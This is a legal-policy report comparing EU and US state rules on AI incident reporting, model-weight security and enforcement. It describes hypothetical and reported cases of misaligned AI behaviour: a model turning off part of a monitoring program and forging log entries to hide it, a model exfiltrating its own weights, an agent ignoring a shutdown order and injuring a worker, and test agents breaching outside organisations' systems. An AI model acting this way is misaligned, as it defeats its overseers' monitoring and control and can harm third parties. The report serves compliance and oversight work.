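The Code's transparency chapter requires a provider to keep its technical documentation for ten years after a model's release. In Illinois, a developer must keep the unredacted audit report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". If "a frontier model" means one that the audit covered, a developer audited in 2028 that retires the model in 2031 could delete the report in 2036. Read literally, though, the phrase covers any frontier model, so a developer that always has one deployed could never delete an audit report.

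## What must be reported after an incident, and how fast?

In the EU, whether a company must report an incident depends mainly on the harm its model helped cause, and a single death is enough to require a report. The state laws require reports in fewer situations, usually only after death or injury, but they also cover a model that deceives its own developer, even if nobody is harmed. New York and Illinois generally set shorter deadlines than the EU. They allow 72 hours for any reportable incident, while the EU allows ten days for a death.

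### What counts as an incident?

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that companies have widely criticised the resulting confusion. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains the definition for high-risk AI systems but expressly does not cover the reporting duty for general-purpose models. A model provider can apply the same reasoning because the definition is the same, but the AI Office may not agree.

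The word "irreversible" could exclude many infrastructure failures. If a model's mistake cuts off a city's electricity for an afternoon, the disruption may not qualify because engineers can restore the supply. The provider would still have to report the power cut if it killed a patient on a ventilator or ruined a factory's machinery.

The New York State Legislature defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

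1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

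METR lists the same four events for California and describes the Illinois Act as otherwise similar to California's law. The states are stricter than the EU on injuries because they set no minimum severity for "bodily injury". A broken finger caused by a loss of control would be reportable under the state laws, while the AI Act requires serious harm to health.

The state duty applies to small frontier developers as well as large ones. The text of New York's law does not require the harm to happen in the state, so a developer whose model is available there may have to report an injury in Brazil to New York officials.

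### Deadlines, clocks and recipients

| Law | Event | First report due | What starts the clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Company becomes aware of its model's involvement | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| The Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | Same | Same |
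| The Code | Death | 10 days | Same | Same |
| The Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | Same | Same |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovery | California Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Determination or "reasonable belief" | DIGIT |
| Illinois Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Learning of the incident, according to a press summary | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
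| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovery of the danger | A suitable authority, such as the police |

Illinois has a 72-hour deadline, and the 15 days sometimes given for it is California's. METR cites section 15(c) of the Illinois Act for the 72 hours. The Illinois Senate Democrats' statement on the signed law and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* give the same figure.

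The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets its reporting deadlines in Commitment 9. They are presumably in calendar days, since the Code uses "business days" elsewhere. The Code allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances" but gives no examples. A provider that hasn't signed the Code has only the Act's deadline, "without undue delay", although the AI Office will probably use the Code's deadlines as a guide.

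#### When does the developer know enough?

Under the Code, the reporting period may start long after the incident. If criminals attack a hospital's network on 1 March and the police tell the company on 20 March that they used its model, the five days run from 20 March. The company must also report if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm.

New York's 72-hour deadline can run from when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or from when it learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. It is safer for a developer to assume that the earlier moment counts. Because the statute joins the two tests with "or", a developer might argue that it can wait for its own formal determination. That reading would leave the second test with no purpose, since any company could delay the deadline by postponing its determination.

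For example, at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a security engineer reads logs showing that an AI agent ignored a shutdown command and injured a warehouse worker. The engineer's knowledge is probably enough to start the company's reporting period, so the report is due by 6 p.m. on Monday. If the engineer waits until Monday morning to tell the lawyers, they will have only a few hours to file it.

WAND's *AI regulation*, a local television report on the Illinois bill, puts the deadline at 72 hours after a developer learns of an incident. A developer that follows New York's test should therefore be on time in Illinois too.

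In New York, the 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require some harm to have occurred already. If thieves steal a model's weights and threaten to use them against a city's water supply, the theft isn't a critical safety incident until it results in an injury, though a responsible developer would call the police anyway. The rule is more useful when a model's deception creates an immediate danger, or when someone has already been harmed and more people are at risk.

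### What goes into a report?

New York's reporting form will require only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. A developer that learns more can choose to file an amended report. Members of the public can also report incidents. From 2028, DIGIT will publish anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

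The Code asks for a fuller account in stages. The first report must cover:

- when the incident began and ended;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- which model was involved;
- the available evidence of its involvement;
- what the company has done or plans to do;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution. It adds a root-cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguards that failed, and describes any related patterns the company has found, such as earlier near misses. An incident counts as resolved once the company has repaired the harm, if possible, and has assessed and reduced the related systemic risks, so switching off the model may not be enough to resolve it.

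The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. A legal commentary, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, notes that the template lacks a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. A company can state this at the top of the report.

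The company must record any missing information as unknown, so it can file a first report before its investigation is complete. It must keep its records for at least five years from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later.

### Three cases under every law

In each of these cases, a large developer has signed the Code and trained the model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It sells access to the model in the EU and throughout the United States, and all four laws are in force.

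#### Thieves steal the weights, but nobody is hurt

For a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code requires a report to the AI Office within five days. Such breaches include exfiltration of model weights, whether an outsider steals them or the model copies itself out of secure storage.

To avoid reporting, a company could still argue that the theft of a model isn't a serious incident unless it seriously harms people or property. A cybersecurity breach isn't one of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, and under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's. The AI Office could answer that losing exclusive control of a model worth billions of dollars is serious harm to property. It could also point out that the Code specifically names such a theft and sets a deadline for reporting it, which would make little sense if the theft weren't reportable. A signatory would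 be unwise to rely on this argument, but it could be stronger for a company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta.

In New York, the theft alone doesn't qualify, because the definition requires death or bodily injury. It doesn't qualify as harm from a catastrophic risk either, because the model itself would have to do something on the state's list, such as carry out an attack without meaningful human oversight, and humans carried out this theft. The result should be the same in California and Illinois. If someone later uses the stolen model to injure a person, the developer must report once it learns enough to connect the injury to the theft. It may never find out, though, because thieves rarely disclose which model they used.

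This is a serious gap in the state laws. Once the weights are stolen, the developer can't restrict their use or add safeguards, and officials would have the best chance of preventing harm before anyone is injured. The developer's framework may partly fill the gap, because a large developer that promises there to notify the authorities of any theft of weights has to do so.

#### A model deceives its developer

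While helping the company's researchers run experiments, the model learns that a monitoring program will flag some of its actions. It turns off part of the program and writes false log entries to hide this. Nobody is testing it for deception. A week later, the company discovers the false entries and concludes that the model could have used the same method to take control of the company's computing cluster.

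This is a critical safety incident in all three states, even though nobody was harmed. The company must report it within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and within 15 days in California. It must also tell New York that the incident arose from internal use.

The hardest part of the definition to apply is "materially increased catastrophic risk". A model that falsely claims to have finished a dull task has deceived its developer, but that doesn't show that it might contribute to a disaster. If a model turns off a monitor, that is much stronger evidence of such a risk, especially if the model could then have done something dangerous. Most cases will fall between these two, and the developer is the first to judge whether they meet the definition.

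Deception during a test can also be a reportable incident. New York excludes it only when the evaluation was designed to elicit that behaviour. The exclusion would probably not apply if a model sabotaged the monitoring of a test meant to measure its programming skill.

Under EU law, the deception alone is probably not a serious incident. It is closer to what the Code calls a near miss, where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The company has to report within five days if the model also copied its weights or broke into another organisation's systems, and within other periods if it caused the harms on the AI Act's list. Even without such harm, the discovery may undermine the company's case for the model's safety. The company would then have to update its Model Report, so the AI Office could still find out, but later.

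#### A model contributes to one death

A hospital uses the model to sort patients by urgency. The model wrongly marks a man with chest pains as routine, and he dies in the waiting room. The hospital's investigators think he would probably have lived if a doctor had seen him sooner.

The model's involvement led at least indirectly to a death, so under EU rules the company must report within ten days of becoming aware of it. The company can't wait for a court to decide whether the hospital, the software supplier or the model was most to blame.

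The states' definition leads to a different answer:

| Kind of critical safety incident | Does this death qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights that results in death or injury | No. Nobody interfered with the weights |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Probably not. One death is far below the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Probably not. The model gave a bad answer, but the hospital could still overrule it or switch it off |
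| Deception of the developer | No. The model made a mistake and did not try to avoid monitoring |

The developer therefore probably has nothing to report in any of the three states. That could be different if the model had kept moving the man down the queue after staff ordered it to stop, because his death might then have resulted from a loss of control. One death is enough for that part of the definition. The statute doesn't define loss of control, so cases where a model partly ignores its instructions will be hard to classify.

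The second row could also change if an attack is still under way. If a model has helped someone release a pathogen and the first victim has died, the developer can't know whether there will be more than 50 victims. Waiting to count them would defeat the purpose of the deadline, and the continuing danger would also justify calling the authorities within 24 hours.

### The incidents of summer 2026

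In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a test environment and accessed systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Days later, on 31 July, Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

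OpenAI and Anthropic also gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

#### Does the AI Act apply?

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, which requires signatories to report a serious cyberattack involving their models within five days. However, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act even covers a model that escapes from a test.

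Lawyers who doubt it rely on the Act's exemption for research done before a model is released. Both incidents happened during tests, so on this view the Act did not yet apply to the models, regardless of the damage they did.

Others read the Act more broadly. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act's text gives this reading some support. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from developing a model, and the preamble refers to serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use". The Code also requires reports throughout a model's life.

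The answer should depend largely on which model the company was testing. If the company already sold that model in the EU, the exemption is a weak defence, because it covers only the period before a model goes on the market. It may also be a weak defence for an updated version, since under the Commission's guidelines a model remains the same model when its original developer trains it further. If the model was new and unreleased, the lawyers have the better argument, because a preamble can't override a binding definition.

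It is also unclear whether the incidents affected anyone in the EU. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups asserted that AI systems had attacked European computer systems. The Commission has asked both companies where the EU was affected.

#### Did the companies have to tell California?

SB 53 was already in force, but it is unclear whether either company filed a report with the Office of Emergency Services. The law may not have required one on the facts above, because access to another organisation's systems is not in itself a critical safety incident. To qualify, the intrusions would have had to cause death, injury or losses on a catastrophic scale, or the models would have had to deceive their developers in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk.

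Whether such deception took place depends on exactly how the models behaved. A model could mistake a company's systems for part of its test without deceiving anyone, but if it hid from its developer that it had left the test, that may count as deception.

The EU and state rules therefore differ more on cyberattacks than their similar risk lists suggest. An AI agent could break into dozens of companies and copy their files without creating a duty to report in California. If the AI Act applied and the breaches were serious, the Code would require a report within five days.

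#### What if the developer notices too late?

A model can also act on outside systems without anyone noticing for a long time. For example, a model with internet access could send the police a false tip about a crime during an internal test, and its developer might not find out until two months later.

The developer probably hasn't missed a legal deadline. A false tip that wastes a few minutes of police time is not serious harm under the AI Act, and it falls far short of a catastrophic risk. But the police would have good reason to complain about the delay, because the tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person and only the developer could have known that an AI model wrote it.

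The case also shows a limit of reporting deadlines. They run from when a developer becomes aware of an incident or learns certain facts about it, so a company that doesn't notice an incident for two months can still report it on time. None of these rules sets a maximum time for noticing an incident. The Code does require signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and business customers how to report them. In the states, a large developer must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents and then follow that description.

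### One response procedure for all four laws

A developer can meet every deadline with one procedure if it keeps a single record of the facts and works to the shortest deadline. Much of the preparation has to happen before an incident. According to act legal, the Commission is concerned that by the time a provider notices an incident, the evidence of what led to it is often scattered and easily lost or overwritten. A developer should therefore log its models' actions by default and always have someone on duty with the authority to send a report. The following steps would cover all four laws.

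1. **Record the time.** Write down when the first employee saw evidence of a possible incident, and treat that as the start of every clock.
2. **Contain the incident and save the evidence.** Stop the model or restrict its access, and keep the logs, inputs, outputs and exact model version.
3. **Check for immediate danger.** If anyone might die or suffer serious injury, call the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Do this even if the lawyers are still discussing whether the event is a critical safety incident.
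4. **Classify the incident within 36 hours.** Check it separately against the EU's list of harms, the Code's category of cybersecurity breaches and the states' four kinds of incident. Write down the reason for each answer.
5. **Send the first reports.** An infrastructure report must reach the AI Office within two days, and reports to New York and Illinois are due within 72 hours. Send California's at the same time, since it can use the same facts.
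6. **Follow up.** Update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send the final report within 60 days. Correct the state reports if important facts change, and consider whether the Model Report needs an update.

The common record should contain everything the Code requires, plus the reasons the incident qualifies under state law and whether it involved internal use. The company can then base a short statement for the states on its longer report to the AI Office. The same report would not suit both, because the full EU version would disclose more than a state needs and the state version would omit information the AI Office requires.

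The following hypothetical incident triggers all four laws. At 9 a.m. on Monday 7 June 2027, a developer learns that its AI agent ignored an order to stop while managing equipment for a European electricity company. The agent's actions destroyed several large transformers and injured a technician. A nearby hospital is running on its last backup generator.

| Latest time | Action |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 8 June, 9 a.m. | Tell a suitable public safety authority about the danger to the hospital |
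| Wednesday 9 June | Send the first report to the AI Office |
| Thursday 10 June, 9 a.m. | Report to DIGIT in New York and to both recipients in Illinois |
| Tuesday 22 June | Report to the California Office of Emergency Services |
| Wednesday 7 July | Send the AI Office an update, if it received the first report on 9 June and the incident is unresolved |
| 60 days after resolution | Send the AI Office the final report |

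This is a critical safety incident because a loss of control injured the technician. If the agent had destroyed the transformers without hurting anyone, the two-day EU deadline would probably still apply, but the developer might not have to report it under the state laws. The developer should therefore classify the incident under each law separately, because even an incident that sounds severe may not be reportable under all of them.

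#### Can a developer report too early or too much?

An early report may be wrong. In the first two days, a company might blame its model for damage that a human intruder caused, or underestimate how many customers the incident affected. Officials could then act on bad information, and victims' lawyers might try to use the report against the company.

The laws reduce these risks. The Code lets a company state what it doesn't know, and New York allows amended reports. The good-faith exception to the states' ban on misleading statements should protect a developer that makes an honest and reasonable mistake. New York's law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

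The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this to the EU's data breach rules, under which a report doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but cautions that it is not yet clear whether the same will hold for AI. A company can protect itself by separating what it has confirmed from what it suspects, and by leaving conclusions about legal responsibility out of the first report.

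A company that reported every strange output would make the serious cases harder to find, and regulators have few people to read the reports. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. Many trivial reports could also make a careful company seem more dangerous than a competitor that looks less hard for problems.

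Voluntary reports to New York could become public. The state exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public-records requests, but a theft of weights that hasn't injured anyone doesn't meet that definition, so the exemption may not protect a report of it. A journalist might then obtain details of the company's security failures, unless a general exception in public-records law applied. The developer could phone officials first and ask how to share the information securely.

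Reporting a borderline case is usually the better choice, because failing to report can break the law and leave officials unable to warn other people in danger. A mistaken report takes some staff time and may cause some embarrassment, but the company can correct it. For a minor event clearly outside all the definitions, the company should keep an internal record briefly explaining why it did not report. If several such events later turn out to share a cause, these records will help the company recognise the pattern and provide much of the evidence it needs for a report.

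## How well must model weights be protected?

EU law requires adequate security for the weights of every model with systemic risk, and the Code describes the attackers that a developer must plan to stop. The state laws require a large frontier developer to publish and follow its practices for securing unreleased weights, but they set no comparable security standard.

### Why stolen weights matter

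When customers use a model through an API, the developer can filter dangerous questions, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. A thief who runs a copy of the weights avoids all these controls and can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), compares the cost of building a model with the cost of abusing a stolen one. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief needs only enough hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (how its parts fit together), which the weights may reveal. RAND put the running cost below $0.005 per thousand tokens, or less than $5,000 for a billion tokens (about 750 million words).

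A developer can't undo the theft of its model weights, because it can't recall or update copies on other people's computers. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and possibly a second. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

### Which attackers must a signatory plan for?

Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure, such as the data centres that hold it. Under the Code, a company first sets a "Security Goal", which names the attackers it intends to stop, and then chooses measures to match. The European Commission's text requires every Security Goal to cover:

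- **Outsiders who don't work for a state.** The benchmark is a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the company.
- **Insiders.** These include senior managers, disgruntled researchers, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and AI models with access to sensitive systems. Accidental leaks count too.
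- **Other expected attackers.** The company has to consider who else might want its models, given what they can do now and what it expects them to do later.

The Code counts a model that copies out its own weights as an insider threat, so a company can't assume that vetting staff and keeping hackers out is enough. The incidents of summer 2026, in which models under test got into other organisations' systems, make this a practical concern, since a model that can leave its test environment might also reach its own weights.

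A company must plan for attacks by foreign governments only if they are "expected" attackers, because the list doesn't name them. The developer of a leading model would struggle to argue that no government wants to steal it. RAND says developers need to plan for state attacks because advanced models may matter for national security. But a company could reasonably reply that "adequate" security doesn't require defeating the world's best-funded intelligence agencies, which may be impossible for a business that serves customers over the internet. A defensible Security Goal might include ordinary operations by state-backed groups and explain why it leaves out the most determined ones.

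### The Code's security measures

The Code's security appendix groups its measures under five headings.

| Heading | Main measures |
|---|---|
| General security | Multi-factor authentication, strong passwords, email filtering, rules for removable media, regular software updates |
| Unreleased weights | A secure register of every copy; alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device; encryption in storage and transit; restricted access to data centres |
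| Software with access to the weights | Access only for people and programs that need it, checked at least every six months; security reviews of the software; limits on how fast data can leave |
| Insider threats | Background checks, staff training, isolated environments ("sandboxes") for models, checks for tampering with training data |
| Assurance | Attempts by testers to break in, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, tests of staff integrity, intrusion detection, a security team to respond |

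Some of these measures address cheap attacks. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device, which is a good reason to have rules about what staff plug into their devices.

The limit on outgoing data relies on the size of frontier models' weights, which take up terabytes. Copying two terabytes takes less than six hours at 100 megabytes per second but about 23 days at one megabyte per second, which gives the security team much longer to notice. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt it.

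The Code also calls for confidential computing "as appropriate". This uses special hardware to protect the weights while a processor is working with them. Ordinary encryption can't do that, because a computer normally has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model.

A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the change in its Model Report. It may also introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. The Code requires outside security reviews only when a signatory's own expertise is inadequate, so it relies less on outsiders for security than for evaluating models.

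### RAND's five security levels

The final Code cites RAND's report only as an example of guidance that a company can compare its measures against in the Model Report. The Code does not require any of RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5), but they are still useful for judging how demanding it is.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multi-factor authentication, access logs |
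| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production, eight independent layers |

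The Code's minimum is closest to SL3, which also covers capable criminal groups and insiders, but the measures don't match exactly. RAND's SL3 includes two independent layers of security, decoy systems to catch intruders and checks on the whole supply chain, none of which the Code's appendix lists. The appendix does include confidential computing and staff integrity tests, which RAND introduces only at SL4. A company that completed the appendix would still have to check whether it had met its Security Goal.

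RAND based the levels largely on interviews with 32 experts and warns that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more the higher the level. For example, some experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought so small a number unnecessary or unworkable. The Code requires companies to limit the number of people with less protected access but lets them choose the limit.

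### What the state laws require

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must describe the practices it uses "to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The New York State Legislature and the Illinois General Assembly use almost the same words. The developer must then follow the practices it has described, as with the rest of the framework.

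None of the three laws sets a minimum level of protection. A developer that encrypts its weights but lets all 800 of its engineers copy them to their laptops has probably met its duty in California if its framework describes this practice accurately. The attorney general could argue that the practice doesn't "secure" anything, but could not cite a statutory list of measures. A signatory with the same practice would clearly fall short of the Code, which requires controlled access and alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device.

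The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) come closer to a general standard. They state that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. But legislative findings explain a law's purpose and do not normally create a duty the state can enforce.

The duty also doesn't apply to a frontier developer below the $500 million revenue threshold, even though its weights could be just as dangerous if stolen. The wording covers modification and transfer but not unauthorised use, so it doesn't cover an intruder who secretly runs the model on the developer's own servers without copying or changing it. The Code covers this case because it also aims to prevent unauthorised access.

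#### What does "unreleased" mean?

The state laws don't define "unreleased model weights". The phrase could mean weights the developer has not published, or the weights of a model it has not yet released. The difference matters for a model the public can use through an API but cannot download. Under the second reading, the duty to protect the weights would end at launch, although they would still be secret and worth stealing.

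New York's text gives some support to each reading. A transparency report must give "the release date of the frontier model", which suggests that a model counts as released once customers can use it. But the law's defined term for making a model available is "deploy", and the legislature used a different word for weights. The first reading fits the law's purpose better, because launching a model through an API doesn't make theft of its weights any less harmful. It also matches the Code, under which protection continues until the company securely deletes the weights or anyone can download them.

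A developer shouldn't rely on the narrower reading. Even under that reading, the framework may have to cover the theft of a deployed model's weights, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from storing a frontier model.

### Weights that developers publish on purpose

Once anyone can download a model's weights, securing the developer's own copy no longer keeps them from criminals. The Code's security commitment therefore ends when the weights are published, and the state duty covers only unreleased weights. Before publication, the developer must protect an open-weight model's weights like those of any other model.

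Neither the Code nor the state laws ban publishing model weights. Before publishing them, a signatory to the Code must find the risks acceptable, taking into account how it will distribute the model and whether users could remove the safeguards through further training. The Code suggests keeping the weights private at first as one safeguard. The state laws leave the decision to the developer, although a large developer must follow its own framework.

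The Code also exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. The exemption covers more models whenever someone publishes a stronger open model. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, an online commentary, notes that most known frontier models from China are completely open-weight, so older models from developers elsewhere may qualify fairly soon.

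The exemption is hard to apply to a model that is worse than the best open model at most things but better at, say, virology, because the Code doesn't explain how to compare them. A cautious company would claim the exemption only if its model were weaker in every area that matters for systemic risk. Article 55 contains no such exemption, so a company that hasn't signed the Code would have to argue that lighter security was adequate.

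After a developer publishes a model's weights, there is still a smaller risk that someone will tamper with the developer's own copy. Many developers of open models also run them for customers, and an attacker who replaced the weights on the developer's server with an altered version could make the service give harmful answers. The Code's security commitment and the state duty no longer cover the weights once they are published, but Article 55's requirement to protect the model and its infrastructure still could.

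### How secure are the leading developers?

Developers' published frameworks are a poor guide to how well they protect their weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median score was 21% for measures that reduce risk, which include security against theft and safeguards against misuse. A framework combining the best commitment that any company made on each criterion would have scored 54% on these measures.

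The scores measure what companies promised in writing, and Stelling and colleagues caution that actual practice may differ. A company might have excellent security without disclosing it. They also found that companies tended to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance. Such a promise would do little to help a state attorney general show that a developer had broken its framework.

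*Security*, an undated talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, gives a more direct estimate. The speaker thought that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might be starting on SL4, but stressed that nobody had stated this publicly. If that was right, many developers had yet to reach a level comparable to the Code's minimum, and none could be relied on to stop leading state-backed groups. This is only one person's estimate, and security may have improved since.

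Any claim to stop the most capable states would need strong evidence. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force has been building prototypes and working towards a standard that companies could adopt. The same commentary reports that companies' security teams want better protection but are trying not to slow down development. These aims conflict because the measures needed against states, such as isolated networks and very restricted access, also hinder researchers.

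### Does meeting the Code also satisfy the states?

A company that follows the Code will already have controls against theft by insiders and outsiders, which make up most of what a state framework has to describe. The company should add explicit protection against unauthorised changes to the weights, because the Code's security commitment concentrates on theft, access and release. For example, it could regularly compare its stored weights with a trusted record to detect tampering.

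The company should also check which models its security programme covers, because state law has no equivalent to the Code's exemption for models weaker than an open one. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations is still a frontier model under state law after a better one becomes free to download, so the state framework must continue to cover the first model's unreleased weights.

The EU and state rules differ mainly in what must be made public. A signatory gives the AI Office a full account of its security in the Model Report, while the states require a public description, from which the developer may redact details that would endanger its cybersecurity. The public can't check a description that has no detail, but too much detail could help an attacker find weaknesses. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" makes this balance harder to strike. A company might divide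 the information as follows.

| Subject | Public framework | Model Report only |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | The company registers every copy and investigates unauthorised copying | Where the copies are and what triggers an alert |
| Staff access | Access requires approval and multi-factor authentication, and the company reviews it every six months | Which teams have access and through which systems |
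| Outgoing data | The company limits how fast data can leave servers that hold weights | The exact limit and any exceptions |

The public version needs careful wording, because state law makes it binding. Suppose a company writes that it encrypts all stored weights at all times, and an engineer leaves one unencrypted copy on a test server for a weekend. Even if nobody steals the copy, the company has arguably broken its framework in all three states. A framework that explains how the company finds and corrects such mistakes will be more accurate and easier to comply with. However, the company can't just promise encryption "where appropriate", since New York could find that too vague to count as a detailed description.

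## Who enforces these laws, and what does a breach cost?

The European Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and order it to take the model off the EU market. A state attorney general has to sue to obtain a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation in California and $1 million to $3 million in New York. For a large company, the EU maximum for one breach can therefore be hundreds of times higher. No developer is publicly known to have paid a penalty under any of the four laws.

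### What the regulators can do

Through the AI Office, the Commission can do four things:

1. It can require a provider to hand over documents and answer questions.
2. If the answers are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must then give access, for example through an API or to the source code.
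3. It can require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can impose a fine.

A recall is the most drastic measure, but it doesn't work for every model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can switch it off for European customers within hours. Once a company has published the weights, it can stop offering the download, but it can't get back the copies people already have.

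It is also unclear how far these powers reach before release. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before they come out, but legal experts interviewed by Soares disagree about models still in testing. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, sees market restriction as one of the Act's strongest tools, but points out that a provider can say it has fixed the problem, or shut the model down and use a different one. He suggests that regulators specify measures to prevent further incidents, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the provider fixes the problem.

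The state attorneys general can use their ordinary investigative powers, such as subpoenas, to obtain documents. None of the three state laws gives them powers comparable to the Commission's to test or recall a model.

| Law | Who decides on a penalty | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission; the Court of Justice can review the decision | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
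| SB 53 | A court, if the attorney general sues | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | A court, if the attorney general sues | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois Act | A court, if the attorney general sues | Similar to the other two states |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum EU fine is 3% of turnover, or €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, 3% would be only €3 million, so the €15 million figure applies instead, which is 15% of its turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, and below that the maximum is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is. However, the Commission must keep each fine proportionate and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. It can fine a provider only for intentional or negligent conduct, and it must first let the provider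 respond to its preliminary findings.

The maximum state penalty depends on how a court counts violations. Suppose a large developer falsely claims in ten transparency reports that it ran a safety test. If each report is a separate violation, the maximum is $10 million in California. In New York it is $28 million, with $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the nine "subsequent" ones. But a court might read "subsequent" as covering only violations that follow an earlier judgment, which would reduce New York's maximum to $10 million.

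### What can they punish?

The state laws mainly punish a large developer for hiding information, misleading people or breaking its own rules. The Commission can also punish poor safety work.

| Conduct | EU | States |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to publish or submit a required document | Yes, if the AI Act requires the document; a missing Code document may be evidence of a breach | Yes |
| Failing to report an incident | Yes | Yes |
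| Making a misleading public statement about risk | Not in itself, but the Commission can fine a company for misleading answers to its requests | Yes |
| Breaking its own framework | Only if the company also breaches the AI Act | Yes |
| Testing badly or leaving weights poorly protected | Yes | Only if this breaks the framework or makes a statement misleading |
| Refusing to let the regulator evaluate a model | Yes | No comparable duty |

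In Illinois, a developer that fails to obtain its annual audit also risks a civil penalty.

#### When a voluntary promise becomes binding

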